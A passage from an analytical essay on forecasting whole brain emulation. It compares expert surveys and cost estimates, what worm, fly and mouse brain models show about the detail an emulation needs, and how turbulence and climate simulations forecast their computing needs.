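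The survey doesn't settle the level of detail. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths rather than molecular details. Yet a majority also said that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible if the molecules are needed to work out how strong a connection is. A majority thought atomic detail was unnecessary, but respondents disagreed about what matters between that scale and structures of about 500 nanometres.

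In one of the questions, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain preserved by the best existing method would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median answer of 41% is misleading because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents also tended to expect others to answer much as they had, so they may not have known how divided their field was.

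Answers to this question did not correlate significantly with knowledge of memory or experience with neural models. This is a reason not to give specialists' estimates much more weight than those of others in the field, and it suggests that the evidence doesn't yet lead informed people to one view.

### Estimates from people working on emulation

Schons, who led the project behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, gives earlier dates, along with costs, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, he puts the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s at about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s at tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs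 could easily be ten times higher, and the dates 10 years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for humans.

| | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues: 10%, 50% and 90% likely by | Schons: optimistic date | Schons: with his extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035, 2045, 2055 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Fruit fly or young fish | not asked | 2029–2034 | no estimate |
| Mouse | 2045, 2065, 2095 | 2030s | 2040s |
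| Human | 2075, 2125, 2200 | late 2040s | late 2060s to late 2090s |

Schons's dates come from dozens of conversations with experts and from guesses informed by technological trends. He attaches no probabilities to them, and his error bars extend only towards later dates and higher costs. His range for the mouse ends around the date by which the typical survey respondent thought there was a 10% chance. This suggests that his central dates describe what a well-funded programme might achieve if most things went right.

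His budget for a human also assumes that scanning will get much cheaper. Extrapolating from the mouse, he estimates that mapping the connections of a first human brain would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a far more hopeful talk by Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company. McIntyre suggested that someone could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million, a thousandth of the first estimate, and discussed uploading a human within five years.

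An older guess for the fruit fly agrees well with Schons. In 2014, Koene told MIRI that a first draft of a fly emulation could come in 15 to 17 years at the earliest, or 2029 to 2031. But Koene assumed that methods for recording brain activity would improve over five years as fast as methods for mapping connections had. According to Schons, nobody has yet recorded every neuron in an adult animal of any species, and the most anyone has recorded in the worm is about half its neurons, for a few minutes.

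These estimates also concern different achievements. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people, producing a generic brain without any particular individual's memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a forum post that largely accepts his dates, treats his endpoint as a brain whose synapses don't change, as in Zanichelli and colleagues' hardware estimates. However, Schons lists changes in wiring among the things an emulation must include. A model that reproduced a particular person and could keep learning would presumably come later.

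Schons doesn't think computing speed is holding brain emulation back. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20,000 GPUs, although they would spend most of their time moving data. At $26,000 each, the chips would cost about $520 million, a small part of a budget of tens of billions. If he is right, the hardware trend has little bearing on when emulation will arrive, because scientists will still be collecting data long after the computers are ready.

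But this conclusion also depends on the level of detail. At late-2025 prices, the chips for a level 6 model in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $110 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, so hardware would again be a serious obstacle, however good the data.

### What a model built from guesses can do

Sandberg says readers should take his predictions with "a great deal of salt". He describes the model as in many ways merely a convolution of his own guesses. It combines the distributions he put in and adds no information about brains or computers.

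Running more scenarios shows more precisely what the guesses imply, but it doesn't improve the guesses. With 100,000 scenarios, the random error in a figure such as the 20% failure rate is only about a tenth of a percentage point, yet switching to Nordhaus's data changed that figure by 31 points.

The model is more useful for finding out which guesses matter. Changing the data had the largest effect on whether emulation succeeded, and changing the shape of the curve had the largest effect on when. The main result, with its quartiles of 2053 and 2080, does not show how far another curve could move the date.

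The most interesting test would fix the level of detail and leave everything else uncertain, but Sandberg didn't publish it. The roadmap's slower trend gives an idea of the result. With the median budget from Sandberg's model, hardware would be good enough for a level 4 model by about 2033, but a typical scan in his model isn't finished until around 2040. Scanning or neuroscience would then usually decide the date, and overshoot would be common. For a level 6 model, hardware wouldn't be ready until about 2077 and would usually come last. The level of detail therefore determines both the date and which ingredient a forecaster should watch.

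## What brain models have shown about the detail needed

A single modern chip can run a simple model of a worm's or a fly's whole nervous system, yet nobody has emulated either animal. Because computing power is plentiful for models this small, the reasons show what else a brain model lacks, and they are some of the best evidence about how much detail an emulation needs.

### The worm *C. elegans*

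The 1986 wiring map of *C. elegans*, by White and colleagues, covers about 300 neurons, 5,000 synapses and 600 gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. Scaling the roadmap's human requirements down by the number of connections gives about 6 × 10^13 FLOPS for a worm model at level 6, which includes metabolites. One H200 chip can provide that. Level 8, which tracks the states of protein complexes, would take fewer than 100 chips. The scaling is crude, because much of a cell's chemistry happens away from its synapses, but hardware has not been the main obstacle to modelling the worm.

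The open project OpenWorm has been building a simulated worm since 2011. Its 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*, explains that the project chose to model the worm's body and surroundings as well as its neurons. The software can run the nervous system with simple integrate-and-fire neurons or with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons divided into compartments, so the modellers could choose the level of detail, but they lacked measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers had recorded only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, and that the project had to infer the rest from related channels in other species. The simulated worm could crawl, but it couldn't yet follow a smell, seek out a temperature or learn.

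White and colleagues assembled the worm's wiring map from parts of five animals. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) treated the connections as largely the same from worm to worm, but later comparisons found that 40 to 50% of them can differ between worms of the same age and sex. The 2011 paper also cautioned that a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient.

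### Signals that the wiring doesn't predict

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts its neural activity. They engineered worms in which every neuron responds to purple light and carries a fluorescent protein that brightens when the neuron is active. In 113 of these worms, they used a narrow beam to activate one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded which others responded. Of the 23,433 pairs of neurons they covered, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, only 6% passed a strict test for a reliable response. Many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

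A signal can also travel through other neurons on the way, so Randi and colleagues built a model that adds up the effects along every path. The model took the strength of each connection from the wiring map and used gene activity to estimate whether the connection excites or inhibits. The pairs for which it predicted a large response tended to have larger measured ones. But its predictions of response size had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than assuming that every pair has the average response.

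Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements helped, but agreement was still poor when the model could use only the mapped connections. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to neurons with no direct connection. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. They found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, about as fast as other pairs.

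*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this second network, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have a receptor for it. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that researchers had hardly studied. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

The model that best predicted which neurons are active together in undisturbed worms was coarse. For each pair of neurons, it used only the measured time course of the response, with no ion channels or molecules, so the results don't show that a worm model needs molecular detail. The coarse model outperformed the wiring model because it used better data, and it needed very little computation. If this holds more generally, including neuropeptides greatly increases what scientists must measure but adds little to the FLOPS required.

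There are several reasons for caution. The coarse model did best when Randi and colleagues drove it through six neurons chosen for giving the best match. The worms could barely move during the recordings, and the engineered strain was sluggish even when free to move. Some of the wiring model's errors may come from its assumptions about how fast neurons respond. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signalling in larger brains, because they have further to travel.

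### A detailed worm model

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is much more detailed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it represents 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into segments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a simulated body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical much as a real one does.

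Most of the detail in BAAIWorm is inferred. Zhao and colleagues checked their neuron models against electrical recordings for five neurons and gave the others the properties of neurons with similar functions. They then used a program to adjust the connections until the model reproduced the correlations between neurons in a recording of a worm's brain. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was typically off by about 0.28. Since the model was fitted to these correlations, the match is weak evidence that the connections are right.

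When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model, activity changed throughout the network and the worm moved forward less well. The fitted model therefore depends on its branches. But they had fitted everything else with the branches in place, and a model fitted without them from the start might do as well.

BAAIWorm also shows a weakness in the roadmap's scale, which ranks models by their smallest part. BAAIWorm is at level 5, finer than any spiking model, yet it omits neuropeptides, which a much coarser model could include. Zanichelli and colleagues instead rate a model separately on several features, including its wiring, the share of neurons it covers, its cell types, the detail within each neuron, its slow chemical signals and its ability to change with experience. They found no model of any animal that scored highly on all of them.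 A forecaster who gives level 5 a 50% probability should therefore say which of these features a level 5 model would include.

### How far a simple fly model goes

The strongest evidence for coarse models comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, using a connectome of the adult brain and a prediction of which chemical signal each neuron releases. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

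dv/dt = (g − (v − V0)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V0 is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is currently receiving. The voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike raises or lowers g in each receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 millivolt figure. At that value, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at the same moment.

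The model leaves out the shape of the neurons, gap junctions, neuropeptides, and any activity when nothing stimulates the fly. To test it, Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the actual wiring.

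They then compared the model's predictions about individual cell types with experiments on real flies, including some that they had published earlier.

| Question about each cell type | Cell types tested | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it respond to sugar? (all ten known to) | 10 | 10 |
| Can it trigger feeding? (all ten known to) | 10 | 8 |
| Is feeding on sugar impaired without it? (all five known to be needed) | 5 | 3 |
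| Does activating it extend the proboscis? | 106 | 101 |
| Is the response to water impaired without it? | 11 | 9 |

Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91% agreed with experiment. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in the largest test extended the proboscis, so always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time on that test. On the other tests, the model was right 84% of the time. It still did better on the rare cases than the overall percentage suggests. Of the 11 cell types it predicted could extend the proboscis, ten did.

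Some predictions were also new. The model predicted that activating a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress flies' feeding on weak sugar but not fully suppress it on strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both. Researchers had thought that these neurons attracted flies to food.

Where the model fails, the cause often seems to be something it omits. One cell type, Phantom, probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, but the model's neurons are already silent until something activates them. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Giving neurons some background activity or adding a second kind of signal would need little extra computation, and neither failure is evidence that a model needs much finer detail.

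The fly and worm results seem to conflict, perhaps partly because Randi and colleagues set a harder test. They asked how strongly one neuron responds to another, for pairs all over the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron matters, in two well-studied fly circuits that lead directly from senses to movement, and warned that their model's firing rates were probably inaccurate. The worm's wiring did better than chance on the easier question of which pairs respond strongly. The animals also differ, since most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire spikes. Researchers would need to do the worm experiment on a fly to find out how much of the gap comes from the animal and how much from the test.

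### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Another way to use a connectome is to fit the neurons' missing properties. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) did this for 64 cell types involved in a fly's motion vision. The researchers kept the wiring fixed and trained the network to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity. The trained network's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. However, Shiu and colleagues point out that the model had 734 adjustable parameters and that the approach needs a clearly defined task. Biologists know what the fly's motion detectors are for, but they can't define such a task for most of a brain.

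Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a connectome reveals without such a task. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of an artificial "teacher" network, which stood in for a brain. The two had identical wiring, but the student's neurons began with different properties. The student often learned to match the neurons it was trained on while the rest of its activity remained quite different from the teacher's. Once it was trained on recordings from enough neurons, often still a small part of the network, the activity of its other neurons matched the teacher's too.

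Their result means that a model with a perfect wiring map can fit the available recordings and still be wrong. It also suggests that scientists needn't record every neuron, which is encouraging for larger brains. But the theory assumes that the student model has the right kind of neuron and the right list of connections, so it doesn't show how many recordings would make up for missing neuropeptides.

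Giving a brain model a simulated body makes a more impressive demonstration but may not test the model more strictly. The connectome that Shiu and colleagues used covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move its legs. Other software therefore has to turn the brain model's commands into a virtual fly's steps, and that software may walk realistically without the brain model. A claim to have emulated a fly this way needs a comparison with the same body running on a shuffled brain model, or on no brain model.

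### Models the size of a mouse or human brain

The largest models have reached the size of mammal brains without wiring data comparable to the fly's. SciTechDaily reports that a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of more than 4 × 10^17 operations per second. The model has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and represents the branches of each neuron. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, called the simulation a technical milestone that gave the team confidence in larger models.

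The Fugaku team took its biological data from databases of cell types and connections between brain regions. These describe mouse cortex in general but don't contain the synapses of any particular mouse. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain has about 120,000 neurons, just over 1% of the number in the model. Schons cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons thinks newer methods could reduce this to about five years and $100 million.

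Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that JUPITER, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, can run a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. These are roughly the numbers in the human cortex. Markus Diesmann, who leads the team, argues that large networks behave differently from small ones, which would be a good reason to build them even without complete data. But Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, says that although researchers can now match the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

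A simulation can reach this size without a connectome because a program can generate the connections by rule. For example, it might assign a connection probability to each pair of neuron types, then draw billions of connections at random. The resulting network needs about as much memory and arithmetic as one with a real brain's connections. Such runs are therefore good evidence that hardware can handle a model of that type and size, but little evidence that the level of detail is sufficient, because nobody has an individual brain's wiring and activity to compare with the results.

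The best-known forecast of a human brain model came from Henry Markram, who said in a talk in Oxford in July 2009 that it would be possible to build one within ten years. His Blue Brain Project was then simulating a small piece of rat cortex in great detail. Markram also proposed the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose as one of its flagship research programmes. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and management, and the project moved away from Markram's original goal. It produced detailed brain atlases, experimental brain-inspired computers, and EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and simulation, but not a working model of a human brain.

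Tangermann writes that the project "fell largely flat". That is a fair verdict on the 2009 forecast, but harsh on the later project, which had different aims. The failure is also weaker evidence about the level of detail needed than the worm is, because hardware was still too slow. Markram's detailed models were compartment models, which need 10^21 to 10^22 FLOPS by the roadmap's figures. The fastest supercomputer in 2019, Summit, reached about 1.5 × 10^17. Even with perfect data, Markram's team would have needed a machine roughly 7,000 to 70,000 times as fast to run a whole human brain in real time.

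### Finding the level by experiment

Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question of which details matter as strictly empirical. They propose starting with the worm, the fruit fly and the young zebrafish, and collecting wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same individuals. Researchers could then look for the coarsest model that works:

1. Build models of the same nervous system at several levels of detail.
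2. Fit each one separately to the same recordings.
3. Use each model to predict what happens in experiments that it wasn't fitted to, such as activating or silencing a neuron.
4. Remove one kind of detail at a time, fit the model again, and repeat the predictions.
5. Stop when the predictions become clearly worse than those of the detailed model.

Refitting the model after each removal avoids the problem with BAAIWorm's missing branches. Testing on new experiments matters because a finer model has more parameters, so it can match the original recordings better even if the extra detail is irrelevant.

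The test must also allow for the animals' own variability. In Randi and colleagues' experiment, activating the same neuron twice could produce responses of different sizes, and sometimes even of opposite signs. If responses from two repeats of an experiment have a correlation of 0.6, even a model that predicts the average response perfectly will have a correlation of only √0.6, or about 0.77, with a single repeat. A coarse model that scores 0.75 would then leave almost nothing for finer detail to explain. This is a practical version of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that an emulation's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

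Parts of this programme already exist. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) activates the simulated neurons that control forward and backward crawling one at a time and compares the responses with measurements from real worms. A 2023 proposal by Haspel and colleagues would go much further by measuring how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues say it assumes thousands of hours of experiments.

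Researchers have also begun to set up standard benchmarks, in which competing models predict a nervous system's future activity from its past activity and its wiring. Benchmarks make models easier to compare, but a model could do well on them without helping researchers find which biological details matter. For example, Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without any data on wiring or cell biology, and the networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want the tests to also include behaviour and responses to interference.

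Simeon and colleagues found that, in the type of network that gained most from extra data, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. Extrapolating this trend suggests that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, 30 times as many as they had. This forecast has the same weakness as a hardware forecast, because it extends a trend by almost five doublings and nobody knows whether the trend will continue that far.

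Finding how much detail a model of one animal's brain needs wouldn't establish how much a model of a human brain needs. The worm is the easiest to study, but it relies unusually heavily on signals outside its synapses, and most of its neurons don't spike. A young zebrafish may be a better guide. Its roughly 100,000 neurons signal with spikes, as a mammal's do, and its brain is transparent enough that researchers have recorded from about 80% of it at once. Even so, a model detailed enough to reproduce a fish's swimming and hunting may not be detailed enough to reproduce a person's memories of childhood.

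The detail needed also depends on what the experiment tests. A feeding reflex takes less than a second, so a model with fixed synapses can reproduce it. Learning takes hours or days and changes the synapses. A simple model could therefore pass every test in the table for the fly and still need more detail to learn where food is.

### Models trained on recordings

Some researchers avoid choosing a biological level of detail by training a neural network on brain recordings. Meta's TRIBE v2 model was trained on more than 1,000 hours of brain scans from 720 people. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, it uses video, sound and text to predict the activity in each of 70,000 small blocks of the brain. The scans use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen rather than the signals between neurons. Dividing the cortex's 20 billion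 neurons alone among the blocks gives almost 300,000 per block.

TRIBE v2's predictions often matched the average response of a group better than any one person's scan did. Predicting the average is useful for research on how brains usually work, because single scans are noisy. But it is the wrong goal for emulating a person, since an average leaves out whatever distinguishes one brain from another.

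Stanford University announced a more ambitious project, the Stanford Digital Brain Project, in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person, compared with an hour or two for TRIBE v2. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

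The Stanford Digital Brain Project will combine two kinds of brain scan. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, explains that a powerful fMRI scanner shows where activity occurs but not exactly when. A helmet that senses the magnetic fields of active neurons times signals to the millisecond but locates them poorly. The project's web page, *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, 2026), proposes that a model trained to match both kinds of data, along with people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scan, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

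This is doubtful because many different patterns of firing among 300,000 neurons would produce the same blood flow, and the magnetic signals also add up the activity of many cells. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a wiring map and partial recordings of single neurons can leave a model's activity undetermined, so scans that combine the signals of many neurons should leave even more undetermined. The Stanford team could still be right if the brain uses only a small fraction of the possible patterns and the scans can tell those apart. The team could test this by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

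Neuroscientists also disagree about what such models would explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. In the roadmap's terms, a model that only matches recordings is a simulation. It would come closer to an emulation if it also predicted the effects of intervening in the brain, because that would require capturing some of the causes of the activity. The Stanford team wants to predict such effects. Daniel Yamins, a member of the team, told Chan that they would like to know where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one.

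The roadmap's table of requirements is of little use for these models. The computation they need depends on the size of the network, the amount of training data and the accuracy researchers want. TRIBE v2 was still improving steadily as its training data increased, and the Stanford team plans to measure how its own models improve with scale. Such results could eventually give forecasters a measured figure for the computation needed to predict a certain kind of scan to a certain accuracy. They would give the figure for an emulation only if a model trained on blurred signals also reproduced the activity of the underlying neurons. The Stanford team's first data are some way off, since in November 2026 it was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit volunteers.

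## How other simulation sciences forecast when computers would be fast enough

Aircraft engineers, climate scientists, particle physicists and biochemists have all used the intersection method, or something close to it, to forecast when computers would be fast enough for a simulation they wanted to run. They had an advantage over brain modellers because they could already write down equations for the finest level of detail they needed.

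### Turbulent flow over an aircraft

The flow of air over a wing obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century. The equations are hard to solve because turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes. Engineers describe the range of sizes by the Reynolds number:

Re = U × L / ν

Here U is the speed of the flow, L is the length of the object, and ν is the viscosity of the air divided by its density. The higher the Reynolds number, the smaller the smallest eddies are compared with the object. *Strategies for turbulence modelling and simulations* (Spalart, 2000) uses a Reynolds number of about 7 × 10^7 for an airliner's wing in flight.

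Engineers can choose how many of the eddies to compute. Direct numerical simulation computes all of them. Large-eddy simulation computes the large ones and approximates the effect of the rest. RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes), which needs the least computing power, computes only the average flow and represents every eddy by a formula with adjustable constants. The boundary layer, a thin layer of slowed air next to the aircraft's skin, takes the most computing power to simulate because its eddies shrink towards the surface. A large-eddy simulation can either compute these small eddies or use a formula for them, called a wall model.

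In 1979 Dean Chapman, an aerodynamicist at NASA, estimated that the number of grid points in a large-eddy simulation grows with the Reynolds number as Re^0.4 with a wall model and as Re^1.8 without one. Choi and Moin revised his estimates in 2012 and added one for direct simulation. Yang and Griffin revised that estimate in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (2020). The table shows how much each revision changes the requirement for an airliner's wing, assuming that the old and new formulas agree at a Reynolds number of one million.

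| Method | Old exponent | New exponent | Grid points needed at Re = 7 × 10^7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large eddies, wall model (Choi and Moin) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 13 times as many |
| Large eddies, no wall model (Choi and Moin) | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.3 times as many |
| All eddies (Yang and Griffin) | 2.64 | 2.05 | one-twelfth as many |

The first revision corrects a mistake in Chapman's estimate, which, as Rezaieravesh, Liefvendahl and Fureby explain, used the average thickness of the boundary layer over the whole surface. The grid spacing has to be small compared with the layer's thickness, so the number of points above each square centimetre of wing is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness. The layer is very thin near the front of the wing, so that small area needs most of the points. If the turbulent layer starts where Yang and Griffin assume, using the local thickness instead of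 the average also multiplies the number of points by about 13.

An earlier abstract of Choi and Moin's work, *Grid-point requirement for large eddy simulation*, put the exponent for the wall-modelled method at 2/7, rather than the 1 they later found. Under the table's assumption, the lower exponent would have made the estimated requirement about 21 times too low. Yang and Griffin made the last revision by letting the grid get coarser in every direction away from the surface, where the smallest eddies are larger.

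These corrections are small compared with the differences between methods. For a flat plate at the wing's Reynolds number, Yang and Griffin's formulas give about 2 × 10^8 grid points to simulate large eddies with a wall model, 10^10 without one, and 5 × 10^11 to simulate all eddies. The number of time steps also grows faster with Reynolds number for the more detailed methods. Yang and Griffin estimate that total computation grows as Re^1.14 for large eddies with a wall model and as Re^2.91 for all eddies.

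### Spalart's dates

Spalart, who worked at Boeing, gave a separate date for each method. He estimated the grid points and time steps needed for a whole airliner or car, and assumed that computing power would grow fivefold every five years, or tenfold every 7.2 years. His "ready" date is the year somebody could run the simulation as an exceptional effort, with routine industrial use coming later.

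| Method | Grid points | Time steps | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow only (RANS) | 10^7 | 10^3 | 1990 |
| Hybrid of RANS and large eddies | 10^8 | 10^4 | 2000 |
| Large eddies, wall model | 10^11.5 | 10^6.7 | 2045 |
| Large eddies, no wall model | 10^15 | 10^7.3 | 2070 |
| All eddies | 10^16 | 10^7.7 | 2080 |

The hybrid, which Spalart and his colleagues had proposed in 1997, uses RANS in the boundary layer and computes only the eddies that break away from the surface. By Spalart's figures, it takes about a millionth of the work of a full large-eddy simulation, so computers would be fast enough for it 45 years sooner.

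Spalart wrote that time would tell how far off the dates were, and told readers to substitute their own growth rate if they disagreed with his. He also called Chapman's expectations for the 1990s optimistic.

Spalart's date for large-eddy simulation now looks too late. His figures for the hybrid method imply roughly 1,000 operations per grid point per time step, so a large-eddy simulation of an airliner would take about 1.6 × 10^21 operations. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, could do that in 15 minutes at its tested speed, or in about a day at 1% of that speed. The fastest supercomputers sped up by a factor of about 350,000 between 2000 and 2025, while his rule implies a factor of only about 3,000. Direct simulation is still out of reach, because it would take El Capitan nine years at its tested speed and would need far more memory than the machine has.

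Engineers have come close to confirming this. In *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* (2021), Goc, Lehmkuhl and colleagues simulated a whole aircraft using a wall model, but they matched a wind-tunnel test with a Reynolds number of only about 2 million. By Yang and Griffin's scaling law, the same calculation for an airliner in flight would take about 60 times as much computation.

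Some of the dates also stayed the same when they should have changed. In a set of slides, Spalart (2012) again gave 2045 for large eddies and 2080 for all eddies, but now as the years the methods would enter service at Boeing. By his earlier account, service should come later than readiness. RANS entered service in 1995, five years after his "ready" date, and the hybrid in 2010, ten years after, and only for parts of an aircraft. The slides also put the number of points for direct simulation of a wing at 10^20, up from 10^16 for a whole airliner. If that isn't a misprint, the 2080 date should have become almost three decades later.

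Faster computers have produced only modest gains in direct simulation. Spalart (2019), in *Thoughts on Very Large Turbulence Simulations*, notes that the highest Reynolds number in channel-flow simulations had risen 29-fold since 1987. The next hundredfold increase in computing power would raise it only about threefold.

### How much detail an aircraft simulation needs

Although the equations are known, engineers still have to find out by experiment which approximations are good enough for each kind of flow. Spalart and Strelets (2019), in *Turbulence Prediction in Aerospace CFD*, describe cruising flight as "under rather good control", while stalls, helicopters and landing gear are still hard to simulate. RANS works well when air follows the surface closely, but badly when it breaks away in large eddies.

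Adding detail can also make a prediction worse. Spalart's 2012 slides compare several calculations of the drag on a cylinder, for which experiments give a drag coefficient of 1.15 to 1.25:

| Calculation | Drag coefficient |
|---|---|
| Average flow, steady | 0.78 |
| Average flow, varying in time, two dimensions | 1.73 |
| Average flow, varying in time, three dimensions | 1.24 |
| Hybrid | 1.26 |

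Letting the flow vary in time changed the prediction from a third too low to more than 40% too high. The prediction became accurate only when the calculation also included the third dimension. A brain modeller who adds one realistic feature at a time could similarly drop a necessary feature because it doesn't help on its own.

It can be hard to tell whether a method has enough detail, because a wrong prediction might come from the grid instead of the turbulence model. In Spalart's earlier results for the cylinder, the hybrid method gave a drag of 1.05 on a coarse grid and 1.32 on a finer one, while the measured value was 1.2. Spalart pointed out in 2019 that even RANS calculations for complete aircraft or cars still changed when engineers refined the grid.

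### Low clouds in climate models

Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if warming reduces them, the Earth absorbs more sunlight and warms further. CliMA (2017), a climate modelling group based at the California Institute of Technology, called the response of low clouds to warming the largest source of uncertainty in climate projections. In the models that warm most, the planet becomes 2°C warmer than in pre-industrial times when carbon dioxide reaches 470 parts per million, compared with almost 600 in the models that warm least. If emissions kept rising fast, carbon dioxide would reach the first level in the 2030s and the second around 2060.

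The detail required to simulate low clouds is fairly well known. The air movements that form them are tens of metres across, but climate models in 2017 divided the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Modellers therefore used approximate rules, called parameterisations, to estimate the clouds in each cell.

In *Climate goals and computing the future of clouds*, Schneider, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) considered when computers could replace these rules. According to CliMA's summary of the article, no climate model will resolve low clouds over the whole planet before the 2060s, even if computing power continues to grow exponentially. This forecast gives only an earliest date, so an optimistic assumption about hardware was the right way to handle the uncertainty. The summary adds that by the time such models exist, observations of the real climate will already have shown how sensitive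 it is.

A rough calculation gives the same date. Halving the width of the cells doubles their number in both horizontal directions and requires time steps half as long, so the computation required grows with the cube of the resolution. Going from 50 kilometres to 10 metres, a 5,000-fold improvement, therefore takes 1.25 × 10^11 times as much computation. At the growth rate that Sandberg and Bostrom took from the Top500 list, a tenfold increase every 3.9 years, computers would be that much faster 43 years after 2017, in 2060.

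The required resolution and the growth rate are both uncertain. If 50 metres were fine enough, the simulation would need 125 times less computation and the date would be eight years earlier. The growth rate was deliberately optimistic. Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer in late 2016, reached 9.3 × 10^16 FLOPS, and El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10^18 eight years later. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes between six and seven years, and the date moves to about 2090.

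Global models have since reached much finer grids. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2023 that the American model SCREAM, with cells 3.25 kilometres wide, could simulate slightly more than a year per day on the Frontier supercomputer. Cells this size capture large storm clouds, but not low clouds. Tapio Schneider, the lead author of the 2017 article, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that capturing low clouds would still take roughly 100 billion times the available computing power, and that he didn't expect to live to see it.

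That factor matches the step from 50 kilometres to 10 metres. With a 3-kilometre starting grid, the same cube rule gives only about 30 million. Low clouds also need finer vertical layers, which would raise the figure to about 8 billion if the layers became thinner in the same proportion. The first factor makes sense if the starting point is the kind of model that climate scientists have enough computing power to run repeatedly over simulated centuries.

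### Avoiding the cost of resolving everything

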